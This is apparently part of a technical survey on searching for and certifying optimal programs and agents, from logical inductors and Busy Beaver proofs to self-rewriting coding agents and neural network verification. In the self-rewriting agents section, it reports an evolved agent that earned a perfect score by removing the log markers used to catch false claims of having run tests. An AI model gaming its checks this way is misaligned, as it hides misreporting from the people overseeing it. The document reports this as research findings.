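Suitable prices exist only because the definition requires trades to vary continuously with prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. But a trader whose trades vary continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must trade nothing at some price in between, and the inductor can choose that price.

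*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes what follows from this single criterion. Among other things, logical inductors recognize patterns among theorems before the deductive process proves them, and they learn to trust their own reasoning. The algorithm is computable but extremely slow, because it finds prices by brute force. With only 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, it would have about 10^200 lists of prices to consider.

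The criterion guarantees very little in finite time. The weights in the trading firm imply that trader k with budget b may earn up to about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is nearly 10^31 dollars. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days also doesn't stop it from being a logical inductor, so its beliefs could be absurd for the first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

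### Agents that test every promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the idea from beliefs to choices. In each round an agent faces a finite list of options, chooses one, and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward of the option it chose. A hypothesis is a rival that also recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The designer decides which hypotheses to consider, such as all those computable within a certain time or all 8-megabyte programs. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

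- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In these tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can always choose between a certain reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, which no program in the class can predict. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests yield 0.5 on average, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it and must eventually estimate at least 0.49. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 0.49, which requires choosing the digit at least 90% of the time. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes this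 share towards 100%.

The theory also covers choices whose rewards depend on predictions of the agent itself. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every mathematical fact would know which option it was going to choose, and would then do better by choosing the other, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to choose the first option almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.5 is always right, while one that promises 1 for the second option gets 0 whenever the agent tests it.

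Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. All hypotheses also receive small allowances, so one that has lost its wealth eventually gets another chance.

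In total, the estimates can exceed the rewards by at most the sum of the allowances. If the allowances shrink towards zero, the estimates are not too high on average in the long run, although they may be too low. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid must have too little money to bid the full amount it promises. Its allowances add up without limit, so its losses in the rounds it won must also be unlimited, which is the evidence that the second condition requires. The agent needs only slightly more time per round than the hypotheses it considers, because it can add new ones to the auction very slowly.

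But adding allowances slowly delays learning. Suppose that in round t the allowances total 1/√t, and hypothesis i gets a fraction 2^−i of that. After a million rounds, the average overestimate is at most 0.002, but the hundredth hypothesis needs about 10^59 rounds to accumulate enough for its first bid of 0.5. A different schedule could shorten this wait, but the criterion sets no deadline. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this because, they argue, no theory can determine how best to use, say, ten hours of computation on any given problem. They require only that the agent learn in the long run.

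Even in the long run, a BRIA need not match the best program in its class. It learns which option gives the most reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds, so a program that gives up reward early to get more later will do badly in tests. The BRIA criterion also does not determine what happens when two BRIAs play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would do better by defecting whatever the other does, they may converge to mutual cooperation or to mutual defection. Regret bounds are another guarantee relative to rivals, and limit how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy in a fixed class.

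### Estimates that no fast program can improve

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers problems drawn at random from a known distribution. An example is deciding, from the product of two large random primes, whether the smaller prime is one more than a multiple of 4. The answer is yes about half the time, and a program that always outputs 1/2 has a mean squared error of 1/4. If no fast program can do noticeably better, 1/2 is the best available estimate, even though the product determines the right answer. A program that guessed correctly 60% of the time would lower the error to 0.24 by outputting 0.6 when its guess is yes and 0.4 when its guess is no.

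In general, let f(x) be the right answer for input x. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε

where ε becomes negligible as the problem size grows. The definition has several versions, which differ in how fast ε must shrink.

This implies that no fast program can predict the estimator's errors. Suppose a fast program S, with outputs between −1 and 1, predicted them well enough that the average of S(x) × (f(x) − P(x)) was 0.1. Then adding 0.1 × S(x) to the estimate would lower the mean squared error by at least 0.01, so P would not be optimal. For the same reason, optimal estimates behave much like expected values. For example, adding the optimal estimates of two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum.

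Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions, for example when a fast program can generate random inputs together with their right answers. The example with primes meets this condition, because whoever multiplies the primes already knows the smaller one. The estimator can then test short programs on generated examples and use the one with the smallest error. As its computing budget grows, it can test longer programs. But there are about 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so an estimator that tests them all needs at least 2^100 steps to be sure of having tried a particular one. With any smaller budget, it may still do much worse than some 100-bit rival, and the definition provides no way to tell whether it does.

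## Computer searches for the best program

Nobody can test every program that fits in 8 megabytes, but some machines are small enough that people can consider every program the machine can run. Most searches skip some programs to save time. Such a search can certify that a program is the best only if the skipped programs are proven to be no better.

### The fifth Busy Beaver value

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a small Turing machine can run before it halts. The machine starts on a tape full of 0s. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies whether the machine writes 0 or 1, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting.

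The busy beaver problem is a very simple program design problem. A Turing machine with n states and two symbols starts on a blank tape and scores the number of steps it takes before halting, or 0 if it never halts. There are finitely many such machines, so at least one achieves the highest score, S(n). But the machines have no time limit, and no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Particular values may still be provable. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

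In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can confirm this by running it, which takes a modern computer less than a second. It took another 35 years to prove that no five-state machine runs for more steps before halting. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online collaboration completed in 2024.

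A five-state table has ten entries. Each can hold one of 20 instructions or stay blank, which halts the machine, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 17 trillion. To avoid checking most of them individually, the proof starts with a blank table, runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry, and then considers each way of filling that entry. For example, suppose the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state. The machine will then move right forever without using the other nine entries, so this one observation covers 21^9 tables, about 794 billion. The proof also treats machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states.

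That leaves 181,385,789 machines. Of these, 48,379,894 halt within 47,176,870 steps. The proof has to show that each of the other 133,005,895 never halts.

| Method | Machines shown never to halt |
|---|---|
| Detecting a loop | 126,994,099 |
| Closed set built from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed set built from repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| Closed set found in advance and then checked | 40 |
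| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

A machine loops if it returns to an earlier arrangement of tape, position and state, or if it keeps repeating the same pattern further along the tape. "Closed set" methods can prove that a machine never halts even if it never repeats itself exactly. They look for a set of arrangements that includes the starting one but no halting one, and in which every step from a member leads to another member. Suppose a machine halts only when it reads two 1s in a row. If its tape starts without adjacent 1s, and no step can create a pair on a tape that has none, it never halts. The set may include many arrangements that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual behaviour.

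The general methods all failed on thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, begins to loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. Another, Skelet #17, transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way and would halt if the list ever reached a certain form. The proof that it never does takes up a whole paper, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024).

A proof with this many cases is hard to trust if people check it by hand. In his 1983 proof for four states, Brady examined the last machines on "voluminous printouts" and reported that he was satisfied they would never stop. For five states, the collaboration used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. The Coq proof generates the list of machines itself, so nobody has to trust that the list is complete. It runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, and a reader who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file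 that states the theorem and its definitions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude had helped translate the proofs for all but the two hardest machines.

### Why six states are harder

With six states, the same reductions leave about 33 billion machines, roughly 180 times as many. Some of these machines pose a larger obstacle because they halt only if an unproved mathematical conjecture is false.

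The best-known example is Antihydra, which is based on a sequence of whole numbers starting at 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2 and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 × 10^−224,394,395. A designer could reasonably ignore a risk that small, but the estimate isn't a proof. The rule resembles the notoriously hard Collatz problem, and nobody knows how to prove that the odd numbers never get far enough ahead for Antihydra to halt.

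Some machines may also halt extremely late. The longest-running six-state machine known takes more steps than anyone could write out in ordinary digits. Contributors have simulated undecided machines for 10^13 steps, but the record is far longer, so these simulations reveal little about whether a machine will beat it.

Even so, the number of undecided machines is falling. It was about 1,200 in 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's September 2026 edition of *TMBR* records a fall from 964 to 797 that month and attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. By 30 October, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608. But the number can't reach zero until someone solves Antihydra and several similar problems. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), although they acknowledge that such predictions have a poor record.

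For larger machines, the obstacle may be the axioms. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, its axioms can't prove that this machine runs forever, so they can't prove the value of S(748).

A time limit would remove these difficulties, so a designer whose agent has a deadline doesn't need to determine whether Antihydra ever halts. If each machine could run for at most a million steps, testing all 33 billion would take at most 3.3 × 10^16 steps, or about a year on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

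### The shortest machine code

Programmers have long used exhaustive search for short pieces of code that run very often. In 1987 Henry Massalin described a "superoptimizer", which looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. It tries sequences in order of length and runs each one on test inputs. One sequence it found computes the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions with no jumps.

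Testing is enough to rule out shorter sequences, because a sequence that fails one test is wrong. But a sequence that passes every test may still be wrong on other inputs, so somebody has to verify it separately. Once verified, it is the shortest correct sequence, because the search has already rejected everything shorter. The search is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10^8 sequences of four instructions and 10^32 sequences of 16.

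In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to look for routines that sort a few numbers. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds an instruction. For three numbers it found a routine with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For four it matched the existing 28, and for five it reduced the count from 46 to 42. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added AlphaDev's routines to their C++ library.

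Reinforcement learning can't show that no shorter program exists. AlphaDev's developers therefore also ran a brute-force search, which they claimed proved that sorting three numbers takes at least 17 instructions. They wrote that there were roughly 10^32 programs to consider and that the search took more than three days. No computer could run that many programs in that time, so the search must have skipped almost all of them. The proof is therefore valid only if the rules for skipping programs are sound.

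The minimum also depends on which instructions the search allows. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples to the published claim. One uses a loop and has 14 instructions. The other has 15 instructions and no jumps. It compares the three numbers, combines the results into an index, and uses that index to read from a 24-byte table where each number belongs in the sorted order. The published minimum may still be correct for a more restricted set of instructions, but a designer whose processor can run Neri's programs has no reason to accept the restriction.

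Program length was also only a proxy for speed. Neri wrote a third routine, which two common compilers turn into 18 instructions. In Neri's benchmarks, AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took between 6% and 29% longer than this one. A designer who wants the fastest program could therefore certify the shortest one and still not have the fastest. Neri's 15-instruction version also needs memory for its table, which an instruction count doesn't include.

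In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack searched for jump-free sorting routines with A*, a method that always extends the unfinished program with the smallest total of current length and estimated remaining instructions. If the estimate is never too high, the first finished program is as short as possible, because every program the search skipped would be at least as long. Ullrich and Hack report that their search was about 100 times faster than AlphaDev, even though they ran it on an ordinary notebook and AlphaDev used a cluster of specialized chips. For three numbers, they could list every correct routine of the kind they considered and pick the fastest. They also used shortcuts that may discard the best program, so a search with those shortcuts can find excellent routines but can't certify that they are the shortest.

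Longer programs can be certified as optimal if many unfinished programs are equivalent. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which puts the values at two positions in the right order. Networks that sort 11 numbers with 35 comparisons and 12 numbers with 39 had been known for decades. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved that no smaller ones exist.

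The proof uses dynamic programming, as does Russell and Subramanian's method for the mail sorter. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so for 11 numbers there are only 2^11 = 2,048 inputs to consider. Each comparison can turn different lists into the same one, and the network is finished when only the 12 sorted lists remain. The number of further comparisons a partial network needs depends only on which lists remain, so one calculation covers all partial networks that leave the same lists, or lists that differ only in how the positions are numbered.

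### The best controller with four memory states

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, first presented in 1999, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) looked for agents that, unlike sorting routines, have to deal with an uncertain environment. Their agents are finite-state controllers whose action depends only on the memory state, not on the latest signal. Finding the best such controller is NP-hard in general, but they found it in particular cases.

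In one test, a robot had to get through a maze in which it could sense only its own orientation and the walls around its current square. Sometimes it slipped and stayed where it was without detecting the slip. The robot had four actions and could receive nine signals. With four memory states and a fixed starting state, there are 4^40 possible controllers, or about 10^24.

Meuleau and colleagues used branch and bound, which builds controllers one choice at a time:

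1. Choose an action for each memory state, then choose which memory state follows each signal.
2. After each choice, calculate an upper bound on the value of any controller that includes the choices so far. To do this, suppose that the robot can see its exact position whenever it makes one of the remaining choices. Extra information can't make the best possible result worse.
3. If this bound is no higher than the value of a complete controller already found, discard every controller that includes those choices.

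When no possibilities remain, the best controller found is optimal. The upper bounds certify this even though the search never evaluates most of the 10^24 controllers individually. The largest maze had 989 possible states, and the search took less than six hours. Running time grew almost in proportion to the number of states, but Meuleau and colleagues warn that it rises quickly with the size of the controller. The method therefore suits large environments in which a simple agent does well.

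The certificate covers only deterministic controllers with four memory states. In these mazes, four states are the fewest that solve the problem. In other environments, a fifth state might help, and a designer would have to repeat the search with five-state controllers to find out. There are 4^5 × 5^45 of these, or about 3 × 10^34.

They also tried improving a controller in small steps by adjusting the probabilities of its choices. This method allows random choices, but it may stop at a controller that no small change improves, even though a very different controller would be better. On a simple task of carrying loads back and forth, the method was slower than branch and bound and became numerically unstable as the environment grew.

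Newer tools often search for a good controller rather than the best one. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) divides the search into two stages. An outer stage chooses a family of controllers, for example by fixing the number of memory states, and an inner stage searches that family. On several test problems, this approach found smaller controllers than earlier methods. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines this search with a method that tracks how likely each hidden state is. Each method uses the controllers the other has found, and the combination produced better controllers in less time and with less computer memory. It can return its best controller so far at any time. Even if the inner search proves that a controller is the best in its family, a larger family may contain a better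 one.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents now search for better versions of themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proof that the Gödel machine requires. Its agent is a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, including its own code.

The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly selects a parent from it, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The new agent doesn't have to beat its parent, because a change that lowers the score may make a larger improvement possible later. The agents can't change the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive, and the underlying language model stays the same.

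The original agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Selecting the highest of many scores exaggerates the result somewhat. Suppose 80 agents would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 200 different tasks chosen at random. The highest score will typically be about 48%, through luck alone. A rise from 20% to 50% is much too large for luck to explain, but small differences between the top agents may be due to luck.

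Agents can also raise a score without doing the task. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from claiming that it had run tests when it hadn't. The scoring program used special markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. One descendant of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Zhang and colleagues noticed this because they read the descendant's code and logs. It would have looked like the best agent in the archive if they had checked only its score.

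Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share what they have learned. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure that produces the changes. This enlarges the set of programs the search can reach but doesn't provide an upper bound on how good they could be.

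The tests themselves may be unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. It had examined 138 problems that AI models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. A program that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore fail the tests for at least 82 and score below 84%. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. An agent that evolves on such tests may learn to fit their flaws, and its score may partly reflect what the language model memorized.

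Even with perfect tests, the 80 cycles would show only that a much better agent existed and that this search could find it for $22,000. They wouldn't rule out a small, untried change that would have raised the score to 70%. They also wouldn't show what the next improvement would cost, because a search may find the easy changes first.

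## Weaker properties that can be checked

Most searches for a good agent program end with a program that nobody can prove is the best. The designer may still be able to prove a weaker property, for example that the program is close to the best, that no small change would improve it, or that it never breaks a particular rule.

### Refuting optimality and confirming it

To show that a program is optimal, the designer has to show that no other program is better. A single better program is enough to show that it isn't optimal, and anyone who can evaluate the two programs can check this.

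*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate for a problem in NP to a proof in a book, which the reader can check quickly without asking questions. If every optimal program had a short certificate like this, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers believe is false. In the lock example, a program of value 0 is optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so its certificate would be a short proof of unsatisfiability, and every unsatisfiable formula would have one.

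Some programs may still be easy to certify. A program that opens the lock has value 1, the highest possible utility, so one evaluation proves that it is optimal. Certification is difficult when even the best program falls short of any obvious upper limit.

A checker that can ask questions can confirm more claims than one that can only read a proof. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a checker that has little computing power but can choose its questions at random. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. These problems include verifying that no program opens a given lock.

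For example, suppose a lock requires "x or y", "not x" and "not y", which no values satisfy. The polynomial

p(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

equals 1 if the values of x and y open the lock and 0 if they don't, as long as both are 0 or 1. The prover has to show that p adds up to 0 over the four possible settings.

1. The prover adds p(x, 0) and p(x, 1) and sends the result, x − x². The checker confirms that the values of this polynomial at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
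2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 2, where x − x² is −2. The prover sends p(2, y), which is −y² + 3y − 2. The checker confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to −2.
3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 3, where the second polynomial is −2. It calculates p(2, 3) from the original formula, also gets −2, and accepts.

A prover that claims a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random number from a large range will almost certainly reveal the error. With 100 variables, the checker needs only 100 rounds. But an honest prover that uses this method directly has to add up about 2^100 terms, which is equivalent to an exhaustive search.

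### A bound on the value of every program

A designer who can't prove that a program is optimal may be able to prove that it is close to optimal. This requires the program's value and an upper bound on the value of every program. The difference between them is a certified gap, and no other program can outperform this one by more than that.

The upper bound usually comes from a relaxation, a simplified problem in which the machine can do everything it really can and more. Take Russell and Subramanian's three procedures, r1 = (0.2, 2), r2 = (0.5, 5) and r3 = (0.7, 7), with a deadline that is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds. Suppose the machine could run all three at once instead of one after another. It would then have nothing for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 until 5 seconds, one of quality 0.5 until 7 seconds, and one of quality 0.7 after that. The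 value would be

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.37

No procedure can finish sooner than its own running time, so no sequence has a value above 0.37. The sequence r1 r2 has a value of 0.25, so it is within 0.12 of the best. The designer can calculate the bound by sorting the procedures by running time and going through them once, without considering any sequences.

The best possible value is 0.25, so the whole gap comes from the relaxation. The designer can shrink the gap by considering each possible first procedure separately.

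| First procedure | Earliest time a better one can finish | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2 at 7 seconds, r3 at 9 seconds | 0.27 |
| r2 | r3 at 12 seconds | 0.25 |
| r3 | None is better | 0.21 |

These three cases reduce the gap to 0.02. If the designer also considers which procedure runs second after r1, the bound is 0.25 when r2 runs second and 0.21 when r3 does, so the gap disappears. This method, called branch and bound, found the best four-state controllers for a robot in a maze. With many procedures, the number of cases can grow exponentially before the gap closes, but the designer can stop at any point and keep the gap reached so far.

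In some environments, even a rough bound has no short certificate unless NP = coNP. Lusena and colleagues constructed a task in which the best memoryless agent earns 20 if a formula is satisfiable and 1 if it isn't. A short proof that no such agent earns more than 10 would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. In environments like this, quick relaxations must sometimes give bounds that are far too high.

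A certified gap is also only as reliable as the model used to compute it. If the deadline in the example always came at 6 seconds, r1 r2 would earn 0.2 and r2 alone would earn 0.5, a difference of 0.3 instead of at most 0.12. The gap also measures average performance, so a program within 0.01 of the best could still earn nothing in one environment out of a hundred.

### Programs that no small change improves

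A program is locally optimal if no small edit raises its value. The designer decides what counts as a small edit, such as changing one bit of the program or one entry in a controller's table.

Checking this takes one evaluation for each possible edit. The robot's maze controller has 40 entries with four options each, so it has 120 neighbours, compared with about 10^24 possible controllers. The 8-megabyte chess program has about 67 million neighbours that differ from it by one bit. If the designer used 10,000 games to estimate each neighbour's value, the check would take about 6.7 × 10^11 games, and small differences in value would still be uncertain.

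Finding a local optimum can be much harder than recognizing one. In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) to study this. A search problem is in PLS if fast algorithms can produce a starting solution, evaluate any solution, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A designer who keeps moving to a better neighbour must eventually reach a local optimum, because there are finitely many solutions. But this may take exponentially many steps if values are whole numbers up to 2^n and some edits raise the value by only 1. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in PLS. One of these is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that moving a single point to the other group cannot increase the total weight of the links between the groups.

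However, these problems are probably not NP-hard. If one were, a reduction could turn any unsatisfiable formula into a local search problem whose local optimum shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. A local optimum is quick to check, so it would be a short certificate of unsatisfiability, and NP would again equal coNP.

The designer can avoid very long searches by ignoring tiny improvements. If values lie between 0 and 1 and each accepted edit must raise the value by at least 0.001, the search ends after at most 1,000 accepted edits. No single edit can improve the resulting program by 0.001 or more.

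A locally optimal program can be very bad. Suppose exactly one list of 100 bits opens a lock, and each edit changes one bit. Only the 100 lists that differ from the right one in a single bit can be improved with a single edit. All the others are locally optimal, but only one of them opens the lock.

Local optimality depends on the list of allowed edits as well as on the model of the environment. Suppose the mail sorter has a deadline at 8 seconds, its designer keeps procedures in increasing order of quality, and an edit adds or removes one procedure. Then r2 alone is locally optimal, with a value of 0.5. Adding r1 before it doesn't help, and if the designer adds r3 after it, r3 finishes too late. Replacing r2 with r3 would raise the value to 0.7, but that takes two edits. If the designer also allows replacements as single edits, r2 is no longer locally optimal.

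### Proof-carrying code

The designer can also check a property that doesn't involve rivals, such as never writing outside a certain region of memory or always choosing an action within 100 instructions. Rice's theorem and related proofs about running time rule out a general method for deciding such properties when programs have no resource limits. But whoever writes a program often knows why it is safe and can supply the reason with the program.

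George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) turned this idea into a practical method:

1. The computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy, for example which memory addresses a program may read.
2. The programmer supplies the code, with notes about what stays true in each loop, and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer goes through the code once and generates a logical formula that implies the code is safe. It then checks that the proof really proves this formula.

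The receiving computer checks the proof against the code, so its user doesn't have to trust the programmer. If somebody tampers with the code, either the proof no longer matches the code or the changed code still satisfies the policy. Code that passes the check can run at full speed without further safety checks.

Suppose an agent adds up eight sensor readings stored at positions 0 to 7. It starts a counter i at 0 and, as long as i is below 8, reads position i and adds 1 to i. The programmer notes that i always lies between 0 and 8. To verify this, the checker only needs to confirm that 0 is in this range and that adding 1 to a number from 0 to 7 keeps it in range. The loop reads a position only when i is below 8, so it never reads outside the permitted memory. If each pass takes five instructions and the final check of the counter takes two, the loop finishes within 42 instructions and meets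 a limit of 100.

Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, but the proof may be long, and some safe programs may have no safety proof in the checker's system. Still, proving that a loop stays within its memory is usually much easier than proving that new code raises expected utility, as the Gödel machine must do.

A program can satisfy such a policy and still be useless. For example, a chess program that resigns immediately never writes outside its memory or exceeds its time limit. However, the proof about the sensor loop requires no assumptions about what the sensors will read. It requires only an accurate description of the processor and, if the limit is in seconds instead of instructions, of its speed.

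### Verifying neural networks

Neural networks rarely come with explanations that a proof could use. To verify one, the designer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to determine whether the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a cat by at most a fixed amount per pixel, and the condition might be that the network still outputs "cat".

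This is hard in general even for networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input violates the condition is NP-complete. Confirming that none does is therefore coNP-complete. The problem is hard because a network with a single hidden layer can encode a Boolean formula. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", a ReLU unit that receives x2 − x1 − x3 outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 exactly when the values satisfy every clause. A second output detects inputs other than 0 and 1 so that the condition can exclude them. The verifier then has to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

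An annual competition tests verifiers on problems like this one and on more practical ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bounds with branching. Such a verifier calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. If the output's range is too wide to prove the condition, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again.

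Suppose a network with one input x between 0 and 1 outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and the verifier has to prove that the output is at most 0.8. The first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5. Combining these ranges gives an upper bound of 1, because it ignores that the second unit is large when the first is. The verifier can instead bound the output separately for inputs from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. The upper bounds are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which proves the condition.

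The competition's main track had 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 24 in 2026. In 2026 the winning verifier solved 3,164 of the track's 3,373 problems, or about 94%. It proved that the condition holds in 1,982 and found a violation in 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

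The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a verification problem is, because a problem that allows changes to a single pixel of an image may be easy even for a large network. The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60% of images correctly. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

Verification can still take a long time for medium-sized networks trained to be easy to verify. In one test of six such networks, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. For one pair of networks, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of images the verifier could certify from 66.0% to 60.3%. The wider network may be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on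 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. A designer who insists on certificates would still choose the narrower, less accurate network.

When a verifier in the competition reports a violation, it has to supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input. A verifier that reports that the condition holds doesn't have to supply a proof, so the organizers have to trust the result unless another tool finds a violation. But verifiers have bugs, and one tool that finished in the top four had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal. Rounding errors are another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers.

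A network can also pass these checks and be useless. For example, a classifier that outputs "cat" for every image meets the condition for every photograph of a cat. A proof about small changes to 10,000 images doesn't cover images unlike any of them.

For a network that controls a machine, the condition may have to hold over time. One approach uses a closed set, as the Busy Beaver proof did. The verifier checks that every state in the set obeys the safety rules and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. The competition includes such problems for systems with two to six state variables. In these problems, the network being verified has to include a model of how the system moves. In a related problem about whether a drone's controller is stable, the model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof therefore applies to this model, and the real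 drone may behave differently.

### Proofs about a single answer

If an agent's program is too complicated to verify, the designer can check each answer as the program produces it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then convince a checker that it is right. The checker is an ordinary program that somebody has written by hand and analysed. It must have two properties:

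- Completeness: some prover can always convince it of a right answer.
- Soundness: for every input, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than s, however much computing power the prover has.

A model is β-self-proving if, on a random input from a given distribution, it has probability at least β of giving an answer and convincing the checker to accept it. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so such a model is right with probability at least β − s.

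Amit and colleagues tested this on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, the model supplies the numbers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be greater than 6. A wrong answer always fails at least one of the two tests, so s = 0.

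The models had 6.3 million parameters, and each method produced a different share of proved answers.

| Training | Right answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the checker's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
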